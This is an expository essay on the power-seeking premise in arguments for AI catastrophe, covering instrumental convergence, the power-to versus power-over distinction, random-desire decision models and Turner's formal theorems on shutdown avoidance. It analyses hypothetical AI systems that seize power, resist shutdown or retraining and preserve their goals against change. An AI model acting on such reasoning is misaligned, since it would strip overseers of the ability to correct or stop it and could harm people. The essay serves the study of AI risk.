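# Stricter formulations of the power-seeking premise in arguments for AI catastrophe

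## The argument from power-seeking and the ambiguity in its main premise

The argument from power-seeking is one of the main arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The argument is that capable AI systems that pursue goals will seek power, since power helps with nearly any goal, that they will get it, and that humanity will lose power in the process, which will be the catastrophe. This doesn't require anyone to misuse the AI, and the AI need not be conscious or enjoy domination. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the case for catastrophic risk and covered two arguments, this one and the hypothesis that human-level AI would set off rapid further progress to systems far beyond any human.

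The argument depends heavily on the power-seeking premise, the claim that some or all advanced AI systems will seek power. Writers have meant quite different things by this. A system could seek power by keeping a backup of its files or by overthrowing governments. Evidence that AI systems will keep backups is not yet evidence that they will overthrow governments.

### From capable systems to catastrophe

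Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises, and so do Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, though not the same six. Most versions pass through roughly these steps:

1. People will build AI systems that are highly capable and that plan in pursuit of goals.
2. Developers will not reliably give these systems the goals they meant to give them.
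3. The systems will seek power.
4. They will succeed.
5. Humans will lose power as a result (human disempowerment).
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The case for step 1 is largely economic. An AI system can replace human labour if it can take an objective in ordinary language, work out a plan and carry it out. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes how developers already get such behaviour by placing a language model inside a larger program that executes the model's plans and feeds the results back to it.

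Step 2 is the alignment problem. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, and the reward can fail to match what they wanted. Bales and colleagues describe a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, which learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Another system, which had to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, learned to pick up shields and kept doing so in places that had no monsters. On step 4, Bales and colleagues give three reasons why AI systems might succeed in gaining power. The systems may far outperform humans at tasks such as persuasion, trading and weapons research. Software is easy to copy, so there could be a great many of them. People may also hand control to them, as an army might with its drones.

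Steps 5 and 6 could be true in more than one way. Humans' loss of power might itself be the catastrophe. Tarsney also suggests that a superhuman AI system might use its power to reach goals that are ruinous for humans, such as turning all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. Or the system might do the damage while gaining power, because killing or enslaving people is the surest way to stop them from interfering later.

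### Instrumental convergence

The remaining step is step 3, the power-seeking premise. People usually support it with a thesis about means and ends. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to a final goal. For example, someone who wants to be a doctor may have no interest in chemistry but still very much want to pass the chemistry exam.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that such values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

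The same paper also proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. If the thesis is right, a brilliant machine could care only about the digits of pi, and concern about such a machine can't be dismissed on the grounds that intelligence brings benevolence. Convergence offers a way to predict something about a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

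Bostrom proposes five convergent values: survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning and information, better technology, and more resources. Each has exceptions. A program that can copy itself may not need to preserve every copy. An agent may change its own final goals so that others can trust its promises. An agent with good advisers may have little need for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of a creature that can do with less intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its brain.

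Bostrom argues that an AI system with mature technology and no rivals would want unlimited resources for an extremely wide range of final goals. One self-replicating space probe could start the settlement of much of the observable universe, so acquiring more resources would take almost no effort, and even a system that cared about a single planet could use the surplus to defend it. But Bostrom allows that an agent without such technology, or one that faces equally powerful competitors, may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort.

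The pi-calculating system would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself. Humans could be threats, and their bodies contain matter it could use. The system might cooperate with humans as long as that produced more digits, but it would destroy them once doing so produced more.

As Tarsney notes, the concept of power plays little explicit role in Bostrom's paper, and later writers introduced it as the common element in the convergent values. The grouping is natural enough, since a dead agent has no power to achieve anything, and money, information and intelligence all increase what a living one can achieve. Unfortunately, "power" is also the ordinary word for the control a dictator has over subjects.

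### A short argument that fails

With both meanings in play, a very short argument can look sound:

1. AI systems will gain power.
2. When one party gains power, another loses it.
3. So humans will lose power.

*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Adam Bales, 2024) addresses the ambiguity in the power-seeking premise by distinguishing power-to, the capacity to bring about outcomes or perform a broad range of actions, from power-over, the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do.

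Line 2 is true of power-over, at least where the control is illegitimate, since nobody can dominate without somebody else losing by it, but it is false of power-to. In Bales's example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and the patients can also do more because they are well.

Line 1, however, is supported by instrumental convergence, which is a thesis about power-to. Bales borrows Carlsmith's definition of power as, roughly, whatever is useful to many different agents with many different aims. Control over other people may be useful in this way, but the definition does not require power to involve such control. Since line 1 concerns power-to and line 2 holds only for power-over, line 3 does not follow.

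Using a single meaning of power throughout does not rescue the argument. If every line concerns power-to, line 2 is false. If every line concerns power-over, line 2 holds, but line 1 then means that AI systems will come to control others, and the general usefulness of money and electricity does not establish that. The argument also requires that humans be among those who lose power. Bales mentions in a note that AI systems could gain power at the expense of animals or aliens, though widespread losses would probably reach humans too.

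Bales rightly avoids calling power "zero-sum", though many people would express line 2 that way. The term suggests that gains and losses sum to zero, and checking that would require a common unit for, say, an AI system's gain in computing hardware and a person's loss of freedom.

None of this shows that humans would keep their power. An AI system with a lot of power-to might use it to control people, or might take resources that people need, and Bales regards both as real possibilities. An argument from either possibility needs a bridging premise that connects the power AI systems seek with a loss for humans. It also needs to say what that loss is, since being under an AI system's control, being unable to build a decent life and having no say over civilisation are different misfortunes.

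Writers can easily shift between the two meanings in passing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, introduces power-seeking as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources, and illustrates it with a system that manages a company's supply chain. It then describes an adversarial relationship in which empowering AI "might come at the cost of disempowering humans". That claim is reasonable, but an argument for catastrophe needs something closer to "probably" than "might", and the definition gives no grounds for it.

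### What a strict statement must fix

A statement of the premise that blocks such slides has to settle five things.

- What kind of power do the systems seek? Candidates include open options, resources, readiness to meet one's own goal whatever happens, and control over people. Levinstein and Rushing, who discuss the candidates under the heading "A Pun on Power", think the effectiveness of the whole argument turns on which kind AI systems would seek and on how far seeking it would harm humans.

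- Do they hold it at human expense? Levinstein and Rushing write this into their premise, which posits natural pressures on AI systems to pursue power "at the expense of humans". A writer who leaves the phrase out has an easier premise to defend and owes a bridging premise later.

- How much power do they seek? Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that even a proof that agents will pursue power would leave the degree open. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, take up a similar point from a critic: AI systems may want power to some extent without wanting it strongly enough to seek human extinction.

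- How many systems seek it? Bostrom's own wording varies. The sentence that leads up to the thesis speaks of "almost any intelligent agent", the thesis itself only of "many". Carlsmith needs no more than "some" deployed systems. The number required depends on the rest of the story, because one system might be enough if nothing could stop it, and a thousand might be too few if other systems held them in check.

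- Under what conditions do they seek it? *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes the convergence thesis as "too-often-left-amorphous" and lists conditions that a system would have to meet before trying to take over the world, among them that it cares about outcomes far enough ahead. Suppose an AI system must fetch coffee within five minutes. If a takeover needs longer than that, the system gains nothing from one, however useful world domination may be in general.

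### Plausibility and strength

Any wording that settles these matters must be plausible, meaning that there are good reasons to believe it. It must also be strong enough to make human disempowerment a serious prospect when combined with stated bridging premises. Neither requirement demands proof. Bales and colleagues advise readers to take the arguments in this area as aiming at plausibility, not very high probability, and a modest chance of permanently losing control would be reason enough for concern.

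The tests conflict, partly because a claim can never be more probable than something it entails. "AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity" entails "AI systems will seek some power", so the stronger claim is at most as likely as the weaker one, and probably much less likely. But if the argument uses the weaker claim, the bridging premises must establish almost everything about what happens to humans.

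Another, less formal reason comes from the parallel debate about whether AI systems will resist being switched off. Staying switched on is useful for many final goals, so it seems reasonable to claim that many AI systems would have some reason to avoid shutdown. But an argument for catastrophe needs this claim to hold in cases where resisting shutdown would cause one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that this requires much stronger supporting assumptions, because an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many final goals. For example, an AI system that wants to sell as much insurance as possible needs customers. Strengthening the premise can therefore remove some of the original reasons for believing it.

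A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let S be a version of the power-seeking premise, B the bridging premises that take one from S to disempowerment, and D disempowerment itself. Then

P(D) ≥ P(S) × P(B given S),

with "at least" because disempowerment could also come about in some other way. Take a weak version of S with a probability of 0.95, whose bridging premises have a probability of only 0.10 given S. The product is 0.095. Now take a strong version with a probability of 0.12, which leaves much less for the bridging premises to do, so that they get 0.80. The product is 0.096. The numbers are invented, but they show how a stronger premise can leave the overall case where it was, with the doubt moved from one factor to the other. A writer who defends the weak version and then reasons onward from the strong one multiplies 0.95 by 0.80 and arrives at 0.76, which neither version supports.

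## Whether power is useful to have or likely to be pursued

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis starts from the claim that certain things would help with many final goals and concludes that many agents are likely to pursue them. The power-seeking premise is also about how agents behave, but most of the familiar observations in its favour, such as that a dead agent achieves nothing and that money buys most things, are about what is useful to agents.

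Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), separates the two. The convergent instrumental value thesis is that power, technology, resources and so on would probably be useful for a superintelligent agent to have. Gallow keeps the name "instrumental convergence thesis" for the claim that it would probably be rational for the agent, given its ends, to pursue them. Thorstad draws the line in almost the same place. Goal Realization is the claim that several things would increase an agent's chances of realising its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several things of this kind. (Thorstad has a further name, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, for pursuit that would permanently disempower humanity if it succeeded.)

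The pairs differ slightly, since Gallow's second thesis is about what it is rational to pursue and Thorstad's is about what agents will actually pursue. Getting from one to the other requires assuming that the agents are rational. Thorstad also notes that several later writers, including Bales and colleagues, state instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone.

### Costs, risks and alternatives

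A billion dollars would help most people achieve their ends, but Gallow isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt might well fail and would take up time Gallow values more than the money. Even if something would be useful to have, whether it makes sense to pursue it also depends on what the attempt would require, how likely it is to succeed, what would happen if it failed and what else one could be doing.

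Whether an agent should pursue a useful resource depends partly on its chance of getting it. Suppose, for illustration, that having the resource is worth 100 to the agent, trying to get it lowers the agent's payoff by 10 whether or not the attempt works, and the agent's best alternative is worth 20. If the attempt has a 20% chance of success, it is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, and the agent should take the alternative. If the chance is 50%, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, and the agent should make it, even though the resource is no more useful than before.

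People often skip this calculation by saying that an AI system "will be incentivised" to gain power. Gallow points out that this could mean either that power would be useful to the system if it had it, or that pursuing power would be rational. It is easy to argue for the first and then assume one has shown the second.

Greater capability narrows the gap between power being useful and power being pursued, but doesn't close it. One might argue that acquiring resources and technology would have far fewer drawbacks for a superintelligent system than for us. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this is a claim about the system's desires, and anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of guessing at those. This is partly right, but a system that plans better than any human is more likely to succeed whatever it wants, and in the example above a better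 chance of success was enough to change the decision. However, a more capable system will usually have better alternatives too.

Thorstad instead doubts the inference because agents usually have several goals. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related criticism that convergence scenarios tend to treat an intelligent agent as a unitary optimiser, with one overriding goal that determines all its instrumental goals, whereas humans and other evolved agents have no single utility function.

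Having many goals isn't enough to restrain an agent, though. An agent with ten goals, none of which concerns people, would have no more scruples about the bank than an agent with one. Thorstad holds back because some of his goals are about other people and carry a lot of weight. Whether AI systems will have goals like that is again the alignment problem.

### Definitions that make power useful

The claim that power is useful can be made true by definition. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then it is always useful to have, since an ability to pursue your ends is useful and a cost-free ability can't do any harm. Gallow grants this but finds it uninteresting. Cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, but that is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to carry birthday candles or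 dance the Macarena.

The definition also tells us very little about what a system would do. It is relative to the agent's ends, so if we don't know what those are, we don't know what power would look like for that agent. For an agent that wants to be left alone to count sand, it might be a quiet beach. Nor does the definition give any reason to think that the agent gains power at humanity's expense. A premise that uses this definition is true, but all the work of reaching human disempowerment remains. (Tarsney replies on behalf of a different definition, based on the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, that elementary results about power can still be informative.)

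### A randomly chosen agent

To test the claim about behaviour, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. The test goes as follows.

1. List the ways the world might turn out, for all Sia knows. Gallow calls each of these a world.
2. Represent Sia's desires as a function D that gives each world W a number, D(W), which is higher the better that world satisfies Sia.
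3. For each act A available to Sia, let P_A(W) be the probability of world W on the supposition that Sia performs A. The expected utility of A is the sum, over all worlds, of P_A(W) × D(W). Sia picks the act for which this is highest.
4. Draw the desires at random. No world has a higher expected score than any other, scores are as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and learning the score of one world tells us nothing about the score of another.
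5. Ask how likely Sia is to choose a given act from a menu of n. If the answer is more than 1/n, the act is convergent in a weak sense.

This is a low bar. With ten options, an act passes if Sia would choose it 11% of the time. Gallow sets the bar low to be generous to the thesis, and grants that Sia has desires for the same reason.

Gallow also includes Sia's chosen act in the description of each world, so Sia can care about how it gets a result as well as the result itself. Many other formal treatments describe worlds in less detail. Suppose Sia mostly wants to calculate digits of pi and could take a break to repurpose the atoms in human bodies. A model that leaves out the possibility that Sia would rather not take the break assumes part of the answer to whether Sia would pursue power.

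Gallow uses Proposition 1 to warn against arguing from examples. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make the first more rational than the second, and infinitely many do the reverse. For example, if Sia wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. Gallow acknowledges that this doesn't refute Bostrom, whose claim is about what is likely.

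For any two acts in a one-off decision, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. Every set of desires has an equally probable mirror image, in which whatever Sia liked more than average it now likes less than average by the same amount, and vice versa. This reverses its preference between the two acts. So if Sia can only seize a power station or leave it alone, and makes no further choices afterwards, random desires give no reason to expect one act rather than the other.

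### Three biases

With three or more options, or with choices that lead to further choices, the odds can become uneven. Gallow finds three biases.

Sia is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, and two other acts each have four equally likely results. The expected utility of the certain act is Sia's score for one world, which may be very high or very low. The expected utility of each other act is an average of four scores, which tends to be closer to the middle. The certain act is therefore more likely than either of the others to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the certain act is best about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. Gallow's own example has three acts with chances of being best of about 38%, 33% and 29%.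 The effect is limited, since with three acts none can have less than a 25% chance.

**Preserving desires.** Here Sia can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or it can change its desires, in which case it will certainly go on to choose a. It can therefore end up in one of three worlds: keep and get a, keep and get b, or change and get a. If Sia keeps its desires, it gets whichever of the two "keep" worlds it prefers. So it will change them only if "change and get a" is the best of all three. If the three scores come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, and Sia changes its desires with probability 1/3 and keeps them with probability 2/3. Gallow states the result more cautiously, as "more than 50%", and expects the mechanism to carry over to many other decisions, though not to all. (Whether rationality requires an agent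 to preserve its goals is a separate dispute: Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.)

The same reasoning applies when an act leaves more choices open. Suppose there are five prizes, one a day, and each day Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. Sia takes the first prize only if that is its favourite of the five, so it waits on the first day with probability 4/5. With a hundred prizes, the probability is 99/100. Sia is biased towards waiting whether it commits to a complete plan at the start or decides each day while predicting its later choices, although in more complicated cases the size of the bias may differ between the two.

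Gallow gives an example in which a bias towards keeping choices open isn't the beginning of self-preservation or power-seeking. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one of the available plans takes the safe option immediately, and the rest begin by playing. So, other things equal, a Sia that commits to a plan at the start will probably pull the trigger. The bias favours acts that might lead to many later choices, even if those acts also risk leaving Sia with none.

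Of the five values on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds support only for preserving one's goals. The model yields no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, better technology or more resources. If anything, an agent that enhances its own intelligence leaves more to chance, since it can't predict what its smarter self will choose.

These biases also fall far short of showing that human extinction is likely. A world without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they responded, which is hard to predict. A world without humans might also contain fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. And an outcome can be more likely than each alternative but still unlikely. If someone picks a number between one and a billion, 500,000,000 is a better guess than 456,034, but it is still almost certainly wrong.

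This doesn't prove that Sia won't seek resources. Gallow spreads probabilities over desires but knows of no natural way to spread them over the decisions an agent might face. Bostrom's claim is about a wide range of situations, and finding some without the bias doesn't show how common they are. Tarsney similarly describes the arguments of Gallow and Thorstad as mainly negative, because both philosophers find a lack of support for convergent power-seeking but don't claim to have a comprehensive case against it.

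### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, attacks the thesis without a model of random desires. The target is this argument:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are.
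3. So a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act in this way, almost whatever its goals are.

Sharadin accepts line 1, as do most philosophers who write about reasons. Line 2 sounds right, but we can't assess it until we know what "promotes" means.

Sharadin defines promotion by comparing acts. Doing X rather than Y promotes a goal if the goal is more likely to be achieved given X than given Y. This avoids a problem with the natural suggestion that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than some baseline does, such as doing nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing further. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal of getting the job, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Other baselines have similar problems.

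Line 2 then needs a stated alternative. If the alternative is acquiring no resources at all, line 2 is very plausible, but the resulting reason would make an agent dangerous only if it had no other options. Sharadin compares this to being told that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, then learning that this means "rather than cook and eat poison". If the alternative is acquiring a moderate amount, the reason would be dangerous in many situations, but line 2 is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

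Some philosophers prefer an account of promotion based on fit, which says that an act promotes a goal if it makes the world more like one in which the goal is achieved. Counting a grain of sand brings the world closer to one in which all the sand has been counted, but gaining a dollar doesn't bring it closer to one in which you have bought gum. Sharadin therefore argues that line 2 fails on this account too, unless the goal itself involves extreme resources.

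Bostrom's examples, however, are mostly open-ended goals such as calculating digits of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. And even for an open-ended goal, as in the billionaire example, extreme resources may be better to have than moderate ones without being better to pursue, because pursuing them is harder and could fail in more devastating ways.

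The comparison with alternatives seems right whatever one thinks about the theory of reasons, because expected utility already works by comparing acts. But it can also count against Sharadin, because the moderate option has to be available, and for some AI systems it may not be. Sharadin suggests that a basic income for every agent, including artificial ones, could keep agents from having to choose between extreme resources and none. But a system that expects its developers to shut it down or retrain it tomorrow may lose everything it has unless it seizes control. The danger therefore depends on the system's situation as well as its goal.

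### Replies to the random-desire model

In response to a 2023 draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, one reader described an agent with a million steps in which to edit the state of the world. The agent can make small edits directly, or it can first improve its technology or gather resources so that its later edits have more effect. The reader expected most agents with random desires to gain power early and use it later. Gallow replied that if the agent settles on a whole plan at the start, random desires are as likely to favour one plan over another as the reverse. Gallow added that plans that start by gaining power may be more numerous, which favours them, but may also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and had no idea which effect would be larger.

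The reader answered that even odds between two whole plans are irrelevant. Random desires are as likely to favour a plan made up entirely of small edits as one that spends the first step on technology and then makes edits ten times as large. But nearly all the best plans could still begin with technology, which is what believers in convergence care about. This logical point is correct, and it also produces the bias towards later choices. The reader added that making the world fully predictable and giving the agent the same number of options whether or not it improves its technology would remove both of the biases Gallow mentioned.

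In that version the result depends on Gallow's assumption that the scores of different worlds are independent. Each plan then leads to a world with its own random score, so every plan is equally likely to be the best, and improving technology has no advantage over any other first step. Larger edits reach more distant worlds, but the distance doesn't affect how likely those worlds are to score well. If similar worlds instead get similar scores, small edits lead to worlds the agent values about as much as the one it started in, while larger edits give it a much better chance of reaching a world it values far more, so technology becomes worth having for most desires.

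Other readers of the draft objected to the independence assumption because we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. This seems right. Few agents would love a world with a thousand paperclips and be indifferent to one with a thousand and one. Gallow's way of drawing desires removes an advantage of having a larger effect on the world. The objection restores that advantage, which helps defenders of convergence, but it doesn't establish how large the advantage is once we account for what an agent must give up and risk to gain that power.

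A more radical objection is that trained systems won't have random desires at all. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it doesn't imply that they are all equally likely. A system trained for a task is more likely to end up wanting to do that task than wanting something arbitrary. One of the readers argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one our actual training methods produce, and that it is far from obvious that this distribution is malign.

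Gallow can accept most of this. Gallow meant the random draw as a charitable reading of Bostrom, and asked anyone who rejected it to say which distribution the thesis should use instead. The objection helps sceptics of Bostrom's argument, because that argument is supposed to work even if we know nothing about a system's goals. But it also makes Gallow's results much less reassuring, since nobody is going to build Sia. If developers train systems to carry out long, open-ended projects, such as running a company at a profit, those systems may have much more use for power than an agent with random desires would. Someone who expects AI systems to seek power for that reason needs evidence about how training shapes goals, and can't rely on the claim that power is useful for almost any goal.

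## Power as keeping options open in Turner's theorems

In Gallow's model, the bias towards acts that leave more choices for later looks most like power-seeking. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a formal theory around a similar idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and they prove that in certain environments, keeping options open is best for most goals. Most later theorems about power-seeking extend their model.

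### States, rewards and policies

The theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems with rewards. An MDP is a bit like a one-player board game.

- A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In the video game Pac-Man, it would be everything on the screen. There are finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
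- An action takes the agent from one state to the next, sometimes with an element of chance. Only the current state and the action matter, and it makes no difference how the agent got there.
- A reward function R gives each state s a number R(s), which the agent collects at every step it spends there. It plays the part of the agent's final goal.
- A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.
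- The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. If γ is 1/2, reward one step ahead counts half as much as reward now, and reward two steps ahead counts a quarter as much. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on therefore gets a total of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … An optimal policy maximizes this total, or its expected value if chance plays a part. V_R(s, γ) is the highest total an agent can get starting from s.

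### The formula for power

V_R(s, γ) measures how well an agent in state s can do at one goal, R. To measure its ability to achieve goals in general, Turner and colleagues average over many possible goals. They write the result in capitals, to keep it apart from the everyday notion:

POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E_D[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and E_D is the average over reward functions drawn from it. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward for already being in s, whatever it does next. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, since the weights on future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ). Without the fraction, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1. So POWER is the reward per future step that an optimal agent could expect before learning which goal it will have.

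In the blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner illustrates the theory with an agent that can take some candy now, or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. The agent stays forever with whichever of the three it chooses. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of n such numbers is n/(n + 1) on average. A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up, so it gets the best of three end states, and its POWER at the start is 3/4. A very impatient agent looks only one step ahead and gets the better of candy and waiting, so its POWER is 2/3.

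One action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads to a state with at least as much POWER on average. The comparison is necessary because almost any action seeks POWER compared with dying. Someone who steals millions from gangsters seeks POWER, but burning the money afterwards gives that POWER up.

In Bales's terms this is power-to, and there are no other people in the formula. (Tarsney's definitions, which come later, are close relatives but more general.)

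POWER measures how well an agent can do on average across goals. A particular agent has only its own goal, so the definition doesn't guarantee that it will seek POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which moving north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and moving north-east to only 2/3, but north is the best move with a probability of just 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals.

### What "most" means

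POWER also depends on D, the distribution over reward functions. If D makes it certain that the agent wants only to be in the shutdown state, then that state has the greatest POWER. Anyone claiming that shutdown generally means less power therefore has to say which reward functions count and how to count them, since there are infinitely many.

Turner and colleagues count permutations. Take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. If there are three states with rewards of 5, 1 and 0, there are six ways to do this. The resulting set is the reward function's orbit. A comparison between two quantities f and g holds for most reward functions, written f ≥_most g, if in every orbit

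the number of permutations with f > g is at least the number with f < g.

The same definition works for distributions over reward functions, which one can shuffle in the same way.

This is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, since an even split satisfies it. It also gives every permutation the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and much of the later criticism is about this.

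### The two theorems

Each policy has a record of how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. Let F(s) be the set of these records for an agent that starts in s. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every record in F(s′) into a record in F(s). Roughly, any pattern of visits the agent could produce from s′ it could also produce from s, with different states.

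- The POWER theorem: if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER_D(s, γ) ≥_most POWER_D(s′, γ) at every discount rate.
- The optimality theorem: let P_D(s, a, γ) be the probability that action a is optimal in state s when D supplies the reward function. Suppose the records available after a contain a copy of those available after a′, and that the agent can get to the states involved only by taking a or a′. Then P_D(s, a, γ) ≥_most P_D(s, a′, γ) at every discount rate.

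The main idea of the proof is quite short. Suppose that under R the agent can do better from s′, the state with fewer options, than from s. Swap the rewards of the paired states and call the new reward function R′. Then

V_R′(s) ≥ V_R(s′) > V_R(s) ≥ V_R′(s′).

The first inequality holds because an agent in s can now earn whatever an agent in s′ could earn before. The last holds because an agent in s could earn under the old rewards anything an agent in s′ can earn under the new ones. So the swap turns every reward function that favours s′ into one that favours s, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. The functions that favour s′ therefore can't outnumber those that favour s.

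Nothing in this argument depends on the agent's psychology. It needs only a perfect optimiser and an environment with the right shape.

### The left room, the right room and shutdown

The paper's main example has eight states. An agent stands in a hallway and can go to a room on the left, go to a room on the right or shut down. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through in one step. Beyond its entrance, the left room has two states, A and B. The agent can stay in A indefinitely, but from B it must go straight back to A. The right room has X and Y, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. Shutdown is permanent, and the agent can never return to the hallway once it leaves.

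If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can only get one state's reward forever. X has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. An agent in A can stay there or move to B, but from B it must return to A, so A's POWER falls from 2/3 if the agent is very impatient to 7/12 if it is very patient.

The right room contains a copy of the left room, in which X corresponds to A, Y to B, and the right entrance to the left one. The agent can do the equivalent of anything on the right that it could do on the left, and it can also stay in Y. By the optimality theorem, most reward functions favour going right over going left, however patient the agent is.

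For shutdown, Turner and colleagues use another result, which covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward, the limiting case in which γ is 1. Such an agent considers only where it could end up, not what it passes through on the way. It could stay in A, alternate between A and B, stay in X, stay in Y or shut down. Shutdown is only one of these five options, so most permutations of the rewards give at least one of the others a higher average.

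In Thorstad's example, shutdown is worth 3, A and B are worth 2 each, X and Y are worth 1 each, and the hallway and entrances are worth nothing, so the agent shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s in the right room makes it go right instead. Across all the ways of shuffling the eight numbers, avoiding shutdown is strictly better for a patient agent in about 72% of cases, shutting down is strictly better in about 19%, and the rest are ties.

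Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that avoiding shutdown is optimal, or tied for optimal, in at least three-quarters of every orbit in this environment. Shutdown is one of four states in which the agent can stay forever. When all the rewards differ, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward among them, and shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is the highest. The majority grows with the number of alternatives to shutdown. In Pac-Man, where a surviving player can reach thousands of different outcomes, perhaps only one reward function in a million favours dying immediately.

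Thorstad's summary applies the optimality theorem to shutdown at every discount rate, but the result depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose the discount rate γ is 1/2 and every state carries a penalty, each a thousand times the size of the next. Shutting down then beats going right in 7 out of 12 permutations, because the agent must pass through the entrance to reach the right room, and the penalty there may be far worse than the one for shutdown.

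### Goals that training leaves open

One can object, as with Gallow's random desires, that training rules out many of the goals included in the permutations. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the result still holds when training restricts the goals in this way.

The argument starts with the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

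Suppose a trained agent enters a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. It never encountered the shutdown state in training, or any state it could reach by carrying on, so shuffling the rewards of those states doesn't change its behaviour in training. Every shuffled version is therefore still in the goal set, and a swapping argument works again. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 10 once, while the agent could instead keep returning to a room worth 3 per visit. If discounting makes those visits count as two, the room is worth 6 in total and the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, the room is worth 20 and shutdown only 3, so the agent carries on. If there are n rooms like this, each goal that leads the agent to shut down has n partners that lead it to carry on, so the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. With nine rooms, that is at least 90%.

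Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are never negative, the discount rate is high, and the agent can't return from the new state to any state it saw in training. The assumption about rewards matters because the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. Carrying on looks good when rewards are positive, but an agent that received only negative rewards might do best to shut down as early as possible.

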